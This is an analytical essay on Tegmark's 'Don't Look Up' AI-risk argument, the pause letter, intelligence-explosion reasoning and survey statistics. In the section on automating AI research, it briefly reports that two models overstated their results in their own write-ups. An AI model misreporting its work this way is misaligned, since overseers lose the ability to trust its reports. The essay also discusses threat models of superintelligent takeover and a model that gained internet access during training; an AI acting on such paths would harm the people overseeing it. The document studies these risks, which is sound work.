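# Max Tegmark's TIME Essay Comparing the Dismissal of AI Risk to "Don't Look Up"

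## What is the essay, and what prompted it?

On 25 April 2023, TIME published an opinion essay by the physicist Max Tegmark about the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will drive humanity extinct. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that people were treating this risk much as the characters in the satirical film *Don't Look Up* treat a comet heading for Earth, by denying it, making fun of it, or giving up. He answered thirteen common reasons for dismissing the danger. He also defended his own organisation's proposal, made a month earlier, that AI companies stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

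By artificial general intelligence (AGI), Tegmark means AI that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks that people can. He counts AI development among those tasks, and much of his argument depends on that. Superintelligence is "general intelligence far beyond human level". Neither existed in April 2023. The AI system drawing the most attention then was GPT-4, a language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI had released in March. Alignment means making an AI system's goals agree with what people want. An unaligned or misaligned system is one whose goals don't, and it can be dangerous without being malicious. TIME ran the essay under a line from its text, in which Tegmark predicts that if superintelligence kills us, it will probably be because it "turned competent", not because it turned evil or conscious.

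### The author and the film

Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before moving into machine learning in the 2010s. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes scenarios for a world with advanced AI. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly advanced AI but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. His co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark was the institute's president when he wrote the essay.

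Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in 2021. The institute had also run several campaigns through open letters and public pledges, including a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind signed.

Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* came out in December 2021 and became the second-most-watched film on Netflix. A doctoral student in astronomy discovers a comet, and her adviser works out that it will hit the Earth in about six months and is big enough to end civilisation. When they take the news to the White House and then to a morning television show, the president shrugs it off and the hosts treat it as light entertainment. The head of NASA, a political donor with no background in astronomy, plays it down. The president orders a mission to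 knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons only when she needs to distract the public from a sex scandal.

That plan might well have worked. But after the rockets launch, a technology billionaire, another of the president's donors, learns that the comet contains trillions of dollars' worth of rare-earth elements. The president calls off the mission so that the billionaire's company can break up the comet and recover the pieces, using a method that no outside scientist has reviewed. The public splits into people who fear the comet, people who want the jobs it will bring, and people who don't believe it exists. The scientists campaign under the slogan "Just Look Up", and the president responds with "Don't Look Up". The company's plan fails and the comet hits Earth.

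McKay meant the film as a satire of the response to climate change. His co-writer, David Sirota, had compared the lack of news coverage to a comet heading for Earth while nobody cared, and McKay used the comparison as his plot. Tegmark acknowledged this but thought the film "an even better parody of humanity's reaction to the rise of AI". He reported that many of his scientific colleagues called it their favourite film ever because they too had spent years watching people ignore their warnings.

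Tegmark writes "asteroid" throughout where the film has a comet, though the difference doesn't affect his argument. He opens by asking readers to imagine that astronomers have found an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then applies the same figures to AI, citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers. He supposes that humanity would rush to deflect the asteroid, yet it has made no such effort on AI.

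### The pause letter

Tegmark defends a proposal from the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its central request is that every AI lab immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

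The request was narrower than many people thought. Labs could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and the institute wrote that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. TIME's *Max Tegmark*, a profile and interview from later in 2023, at first described the letter as a call to pause all development, and the magazine printed a correction.

The institute's first reason was that the companies were caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. Its second was the stakes, which it set out by asking whether people want machines to swamp them with propaganda, take over every job, including the ones they enjoy, and become nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace them, at the risk of losing control of civilisation. It argued that unelected technology leaders should not decide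 such things for everyone. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that that point had come.

During the six-month pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce. Governments were to speed up work on AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) concedes that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and describes the pause as a way to get the competing companies to coordinate.

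The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the press reported it on 29 March. That day, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) listed among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. Bengio and Russell had advised the institute's staff on the text, but most signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

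Early counts of the signatures vary widely. Two days after the release, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number at more than 1,800. The same day, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put it at over 30,000. Vetting probably explains the difference. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before the embargo lifted, pranksters had added the names of people who never signed, and the institute was still checking the list. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810 signatures.

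### From the letter to the essay

Tegmark was the public face of this campaign and spent its first days answering critics. Some accused Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute, of trying to slow down a competitor. Tegmark told Reuters that the charge was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The essay appeared just under four weeks after the letter became public, and several of its thirteen replies answer objections that critics raised in the letter's first week.

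The most common complaint was that talk of runaway AI distracts from the harm AI already does. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the risks had never been about "too powerful" AI, and pointed instead to the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that the letter fed the hype and would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. In the essay, Tegmark lists more than a dozen present harms and says he wants more attention paid to all of them. But he argues that keeping quiet about extinction because of these harms is like refusing to mention an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

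Other critics feared that rivals abroad would use the six months to catch up. Tegmark calls "But China!" the objection to the pause he hears most loudly. He doubts that half a year would change the outcome of a geopolitical race. He also doubts that either side could win one, because superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it. The institute's staff had given much the same answer in March.

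Tegmark is more interested in why people won't take the danger seriously than in how the pause would work. Andrew Ng, a well-known deep learning researcher, had called the moratorium "a terrible idea" partly because, as Kahn reported, he saw no realistic way to carry it out unless governments enforced it. Tegmark doesn't discuss enforcement. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had complained that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and the institute's staff had suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Tegmark just writes of "larger-than-GPT4 models", which refers to size rather than power.

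Tegmark quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", and Hassabis of DeepMind, who had spoken against moving fast and breaking things. Neither had agreed to the pause. Tegmark believes both mean well and blames commercial and geopolitical pressure, writing that "no player can pause alone."

The essay is also blunter than the letter. In the letter, the institute never mentions extinction, and the word "superintelligence" appears only in a footnote, as the title of a book. Some people signed it because they were worried about propaganda or jobs. Tegmark writes about superintelligence from the second paragraph on, and complains that most people who take AGI seriously will discuss any risk except superintelligence.

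TIME had already published an even blunter essay on 29 March, the day the press reported the letter. In it Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, explained why he had not signed. He respected those who had, and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. But he thought that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes. He replied that he was not, but that he was asking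 countries to accept some risk of nuclear retaliation from the data centre's owner.

The pause looks modest next to that. The two men describe nearly the same danger, a machine that wipes people out without malice while pursuing some other goal, but they differ over the odds and what to ask for. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die. Tegmark starts from a 10% chance of extinction and ends by insisting that there is "still time for us to slow down". He evidently still valued Yudkowsky's piece, since he links to it as one of the rare exceptions to the mainstream media's silence.

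Tegmark made his case in April in an interview of more than two and a half hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They spent about 25 minutes on the open letter and a later segment on how AI might kill everyone. The show notes list "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander's essay about how competition can push people into outcomes that none of them want. Tegmark thinks the AI companies have the same problem.

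### Thirteen things to say about an asteroid

After making the asteroid comparison and summarizing the film, Tegmark replies to thirteen dismissive remarks about AI, each in its own short section. The heading of each section is the remark itself, in quotation marks, which Tegmark has rewritten to be about an asteroid.

| Heading in the essay | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | AGI and superintelligence are impossible |
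| "It won't hit us for a long time" | They are decades away |
| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Present harms matter more |
| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | Progress will stall at AGI |
| "The asteroid will almost stop" | Progress beyond AGI will be slow |
| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | Superintelligence will be harmless, kind or easy to control |
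| "We've already taken all necessary precautions" | The industry is careful enough |
| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | The benefits are too great to give up |
| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | A pause would hand the lead to China |
| "Don't talk about the asteroid" | Companies, researchers and the media avoid the subject |
| "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid" | Humanity has it coming |
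| "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" | AI would be a worthy successor to us |
| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can stop it |

The replies vary widely in length. The sections on whether progress will stop or slow down after AGI run to several paragraphs, with a long quotation from the mathematician I. J. Good, while the claim that humanity deserves its fate gets one sentence. Some of the thirteen aren't really arguments that somebody has made. "Don't talk about the asteroid" refers to people's silence about the risk. "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" is also mostly based on silence, because Tegmark noticed that politicians, journalists and AI researchers seldom mention superintelligence and inferred that they must be assuming it won't come. The only person he quotes by name as dismissing the risk is Ng, who joked in 2016 that worrying about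 AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

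## How does the essay get from today's AI to the loss of human control?

Tegmark never sets out his argument in one place. He scatters the steps over about half of his thirteen replies, and the rest deal mostly with people's motives and with policy. In brief, he answers the remarks like this:

| Objection | Tegmark's answer |
|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | Intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do too |
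| It is decades away | Leading researchers now say 20 years or less |
| It distracts from present harms | Extinction would end those as well |
| Progress will stop at AGI | An AGI could design a better AI |
| Progress will slow after AGI | It would find better designs than today's language models |
| Superintelligence will be harmless | Competence and different goals are enough to kill us |
| The industry is careful | It has broken every rule on the "don't-do list" |
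| The benefits are too great | We get them only if the AI is aligned |
| China would overtake | Nobody wins a suicide race |
| Better not to mention it | Talking about it is the first step |
| Humanity deserves it | Misanthropes have no right to doom everyone else |
| AI is our worthy successor | It would probably lack consciousness and compassion |
| Nobody can stop it | Not trying guarantees failure |

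Put in order, the steps that lead to the loss of control are these:

1. Intelligence is information processing, so a machine can have it without having a brain.
2. An AGI can do AI research.
3. Somebody will set it to that work.
4. With fewer humans in the loop, and eventually none, each round of improvement takes less time.
5. The AGI finds better designs, not just larger language models, and these carry it far past human level.
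6. Almost any open-ended goal gives the resulting superintelligence a reason to preserve itself and gather resources.
7. Its goals differ from ours, and humans die as a side effect.

Tegmark calls people who think that only brains can be intelligent "carbon chauvinists", and invites them to say publicly which tasks AI will never do. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work on AI and algorithmic news selection*, he also rejects the belief that engineers must understand human intelligence before they can build something smarter. He points out that it took about a hundred years longer to work out how birds fly than to build a machine that flew faster than they do. This seems right, since the argument depends only on machines getting results at least as good as people's, whether or not they think the same way.

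Tegmark relies on other people's judgments about timing. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, had cut his estimate for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less. Microsoft researchers had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Bengio thought it basically passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. But a model can converse like a person without being able to do research, so passing the Turing test is weak evidence about the step that matters most here.

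As evidence that someone would set an AGI to work on AI, Tegmark linked in 2023 to a news story about ChaosGPT, a program built on GPT-4. Its user had told it to destroy humanity, but it only tweeted about its plans. Stronger evidence has appeared since. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Companies now treat the prospect as a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

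### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The central idea, that a machine could take over the design of machines, comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

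When Tegmark quotes this, he wrongly adds in brackets that Good's machine is "what we now call AGI". He defines AGI as AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Good's machine far outdoes the cleverest person at all intellectual tasks, so by Tegmark's own definitions it is a superintelligence. The error matters because he is using Good to answer people who assume that progress will stall at AGI. Good's passage starts with a superintelligence that somebody has already built, and it gives no reason to think that an AGI could produce one.

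The argument still works, but for a different reason. Tegmark counts AI development among the things an AGI can do, and because an AGI is software, a company with enough chips could run thousands of copies day and night. Research could then speed up even if no copy were cleverer than the researcher it replaced. But Good's "unquestionably" no longer applies. A machine that far surpasses every human designer will come up with better designs almost by definition, whereas a large workforce of merely competent AI researchers might run short of chips for its experiments or find each advance harder than the last, and whether it would is an empirical question.

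There is some reason to take the shortage of chips seriously. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress on the assumption that finding better algorithms itself takes computing power. In this model, software improvements alone can't produce runaway progress. That result depends on the assumption, which the model doesn't establish. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers some evidence for it. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and supports the view that some advances show their benefits only when developers scale them up. An AGI might therefore need to run many experiments that use a lot of computing power to recognise the next advance of this kind. As evidence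 on the other side, Epoch AI cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a frontier model, V3, in under 2.8 million hours of chip time although export controls had limited its access to the best chips.

Irving John Good claimed that "the survival of man" depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Tegmark sees the prospect of such a machine as a reason to slow down. He does quote Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and the two disagree mainly about how likely that is.

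### How fast could it go?

Tegmark says that the step from AGI to superintelligence will probably take less than a year. He cites a forecast on Metaculus, which he calls "a reputable prediction market", though the site pools people's forecasts without asking them to bet money. The forecast is weak evidence for a timetable because it reflects what a group of interested people believed in 2023, and nobody can check it until somebody builds an AGI.

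Tegmark's second argument is about speed. Technology has long helped to build better technology, with results such as Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years. Tegmark thinks that as people drop out of this process, the time per doubling may shrink from years to "weeks or hours". He adds that only physics sets the final limit, which allows a lump of matter to do about a quadrillion quintillion (10^33) times more computing than the state of the art in 2023.

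The limit comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could possibly run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

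Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build his "ultimate laptop." It would have to turn all of its mass into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that isn't converted to energy, he gets about 10^40 operations a second.

A factor of 10^33 sounds as though it must take forever, or else as though it guarantees something enormous. It does neither. Since 2^110 is about 10^33, it takes roughly 110 doublings. Lloyd's ordinary-matter figure, set against the same starting point, takes about 74. How long that is depends on the time per doubling:

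| Time per doubling | To the ultimate limit (110 doublings) | To the ordinary-matter figure (74 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 110 years | 74 years |
| One week | About two years | About a year and a half |
| One hour | Under five days | About three days |

Lowering Lloyd's limit by a factor of tens of billions would shorten the time needed to reach it by only a third. Cutting the doubling time from a year to an hour would make that time almost nine thousand times shorter. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends on the doubling time he assumes, and Lloyd's limit provides no evidence for that assumption. Lloyd himself calculated that computers would take 250 years to reach the limit at the pace of Moore's law, and he thought it highly unlikely that Moore's law would last.

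The doubling time also doesn't have to stay constant. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, all 110 take about ten years. If each takes 10% longer, because the easy ideas are found first, they take more than 350,000 years. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Hardware also can't double every hour in any way we know of, since a chip takes months to make. Such fast doublings would have to come from software, which Lloyd's limit doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every four to five months, with people still running the research. AI would have to speed this up about twentyfold to reach weekly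 doublings and more than three-thousandfold to reach hourly ones.

Loss of control, in Tegmark's argument, requires a system well beyond human level but nowhere near the limits of physics. Lloyd's result is useful here because it shows that physics won't stop AI from advancing once it gets close to human level.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

In 2026 the leading companies published figures on AI's role in building AI, and they are hard to reconcile. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) cites the lab's safety report, which put the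 AI-written share of production code at over 75% but found that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

These may conflict less than they seem to. The self-improvement here is AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is very different from Tegmark's loop, which has no humans in it. AI's help may also be what keeps progress steady as the research gets harder.

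The most dramatic figures come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code held back from training. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

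One would expect a bend like that at the start of an intelligence explosion, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. In that case the loss would also drop steeply, but only until OpenAI had caught up. To explain why the loss broke from its trend while two broader measures of capability didn't, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, a hypothesis summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the reason, a model can get much better at prediction without a matching jump in what it can do.

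AI progress has sped up at times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. People credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that write code for its researchers, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI agents were the cause, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up again too.

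The most direct test of Good's idea is to ask AI to invent something that improves AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so it's hard to say how much they invented. The test covered only one method, and a successor to either of the first two models could succeed by spring. Still, the results suggest that writing most of a lab's code is a different ability from coming up with its best ideas, and Good's argument depends on AI being able to come up with the ideas.

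Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI is automating. They also ask whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work. Tegmark assumes it does, and he could well be right, but this doesn't follow from Good's argument, because an AGI that can do AI research can presumably do alignment research too.

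### Better designs, or better data?

Tegmark says he often hears that large language models could never improve themselves very fast. He replies that I. J. Good never assumed an AI would keep the same design as it improved itself. Humans advanced by inventing printing, universities and computers, he says, not by growing bigger brains. He argues that better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain beat GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data, on 12 watts of power.

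Einstein's brain proves that such a design is possible, but not that it's easy to find, and evolution took a very long time to produce it.

Tegmark was right that progress wouldn't come just from making models larger. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

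But the gains have come mostly from better data rather than the radically smarter architectures that he had in mind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models only 3.7 times. Their experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so they could have missed designs that help only at scale. If the result holds for large models, though, an AGI trying to improve quickly might spend much of its time collecting and filtering text.

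### Why would it kill us?

If an intelligence explosion did produce a superintelligence, Tegmark thinks nearly any open-ended goal would lead it to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require malice. Tegmark's example is the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction "not because we were rhino-haters" but because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns.

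The rhino example illustrates killing without hatred, but it is a slightly odd fit for killing by accident, since poachers shoot rhinos on purpose for their horns. Tegmark's orangutan, whose forest people are clearing, better illustrates death as a side effect. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes the side-effect argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that "we tend to die as a side effect" if powerful AIs don't care about us and are using the world's resources for their own ends.

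Tegmark also responds to the claim that AI can't have goals. He says somebody running from a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort in hearing that the missile has no goals. That seems a fair reply, since the danger lies in what the missile does.

The argument depends heavily on the words "open-ended." A system told to make as much money as possible never finishes, so more time and resources always help it, whereas a system told to book a flight is done once the flight is booked. Tegmark doesn't ask whether developers could limit AI to tasks that end, although people plainly want it for open-ended tasks too.

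Tegmark does give reasons to expect AI to have the wrong goals. He says researchers have no trustworthy plan for alignment, AI is gaining power faster than they are learning to align it, and the space of possible minds is so vast that one we stumble into probably won't share our values. The last reason is the weakest, because developers don't pick minds at random. They train them on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, and the host of Clearer Thinking suggests to Soares that today's assistants mostly are helpful. People still disagree about whether training gives a system good goals or only good behaviour, and Tegmark doesn't discuss this.

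Tegmark leaves out the takeover almost entirely. He never explains how a superintelligence on somebody's servers would come to control factories, money or weapons, or why people would fail to switch it off. His one concrete example is an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, and he immediately adds that something more banal is likelier. He thinks we could no more predict the details than the rhinos could. That may well be true, but it leaves his account with a motive and an outcome and no explanation of how one leads to the other. The rhino analogy will persuade readers who already believe that much greater intelligence brings control. It is weaker for readers who doubt this, because rhinos had no say in building humans, whereas people are building AI.

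### The "don't-do list"

Tegmark says that people who really feared an intelligence explosion would not teach a powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets outsiders build it into their own software), or start an arms race. He calls these rules conventional past wisdom, without saying whose, and accuses the industry of breaking all four.

AI companies no longer follow the ban on coding. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. Tegmark objected that coding makes recursive self-improvement easier, which is partly why companies now want AI to code.

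The internet rule has partly returned. OpenAI (November 2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs its frontier training without live internet access, a measure it took after a research model had gained some. This applies to training but not to finished products, which routinely search the web. It also addresses only part of Tegmark's worry. He wanted AI to learn no more than it needed to help us, and nothing about how to manipulate people or gain power, but a model trained on a stored copy of the web has still been exposed to plenty of material on both.

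AI companies routinely offer public APIs. DeepSeek and others go further and publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they can no longer cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous.

The race between AI companies is speeding up. The News International reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, and that its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. There are some signs of second thoughts. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", because he wants the companies to agree on shared safety measures. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. But Lorica reports that Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

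## How was the essay received, and does its asteroid comparison hold?

The press coverage was mixed. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, a story for the technology site Futurism, Maggie Harrison Dupré called Tegmark's claim "pretty provocative", since many experts think AGI is a long way off or will never arrive. She didn't find his answer to them very convincing. She thought the Microsoft paper about "sparks" of AGI read more like marketing, but she took Bengio's warning seriously because it dealt with how little anyone understands existing systems. She was closer to Tegmark on policy, writing that many experts want to slow down whether or not AGI is near. She repeated his survey figure without comment.

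People on forums devoted to AI risk received the essay more favourably. One reader called it a favourite to send to newcomers, because anyone can see that an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everyone is bad. Another pointed out that the survey figure covered only the 17% of contacted researchers who had replied.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to this way of talking about AI risk. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but rejected their worries. Arguing on Twitter that spring with Yudkowsky, Tegmark and others, he complained of "scaremongering about an asteroid".

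### Do half of AI researchers think that?

Tegmark says half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or higher. The asteroid in his comparison has the same odds, so the comparison depends heavily on whether that figure is right.

It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Three of its questions bear on extinction:

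| What the survey asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (149 answers) |
| Human inability to control future AI causing the same thing | 10% (162 answers) |

High-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the first question, 48% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero. Because almost nobody answered between 5% and 10%, it is roughly accurate to say either that the median was 5% or that half of respondents gave at least 10%. Someone reporting the survey can therefore make it sound twice as alarming by choosing the second summary.

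Tegmark's wording doesn't exactly match any of the three questions. The first covers more than extinction, and respondents had to assume that very powerful machines will arrive. The second is the closest to what he wrote, but its median answer was 5%, so fewer than half of those 149 people can have answered 10% or more. The third does support "half", but it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

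The third result is also strange. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route, yet it got the higher median. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that respondents may have found a specific story more believable than a vague one, which is a well-known error in judging probabilities. Either way, the numbers aren't very reliable.

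### The "4% response rate"

Critics included the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin, Maria Gunther of the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. They objected mainly to the survey's small number of answers, including its response rate of only 4% (162 answers from 4,271 researchers contacted).

That isn't the response rate, though, which was 17%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she shows most questions to only a random fraction of respondents because she has many to ask. She reports that in the 2023 edition, which worked in much the same way, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most skipped question got answers from 90%. So the groups of 149 and 162 were small because the survey had put the question to few people.

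Small random samples do make a result less precise. Tegmark replied to his critics that the margin of error was 4 percentage points. With 162 answers and a result near 50%, that is one standard error, so about a third of such samples would miss the true figure by more. Pollsters usually quote a margin that covers 95% of samples, which here is nearly 8 points. "Half" could then be anything from about 42% to 58%, which would still be fine for a newspaper-style summary.

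But the margin of error covers only random sampling error, and the bigger worry is the 83% of researchers who never replied. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the result suffers from non-response bias, which collecting more answers from the same sort of people won't fix. For example, if 30% of the nonrespondents would have given 10% or more, compared with 48% of those who answered, the true share would be about a third. Nobody knows the real figure for the nonrespondents, so Tegmark's reply doesn't settle the matter, even with the margin corrected.

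Grace has better evidence than that. The invitation to the 2023 survey described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. She paid people to take part, partly so that those without strong feelings would respond. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Most tellingly, respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

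This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people packed the survey, but it doesn't rule out that sceptics stayed away. Grace knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, though she doubts it was that many. She also defends only a median of at least 5%. Tegmark claims that half of researchers say 10% or more, and a fairly small bias would be enough to make that false without changing her median.

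The survey's 17% response rate is ordinary. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys sent to more people had lower rates. It also cites a later survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

### The larger survey, and a man who declined to take it

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with nearly four times as many respondents. It contacted around 20,000 people who had published in six venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Tegmark's "half" is therefore close to the result for one wording but well above the result for another.

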